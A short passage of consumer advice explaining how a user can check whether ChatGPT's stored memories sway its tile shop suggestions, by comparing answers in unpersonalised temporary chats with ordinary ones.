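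She can also look for hidden influence without reading any log. ChatGPT's temporary chats have an unpersonalised setting that uses no memories or custom instructions. She could ask for tile shops several times with that setting and several times without it. If Mill Road came first only in the personalised chats, something the assistant had stored would be a likely cause, even if her summary page never mentioned the shop.
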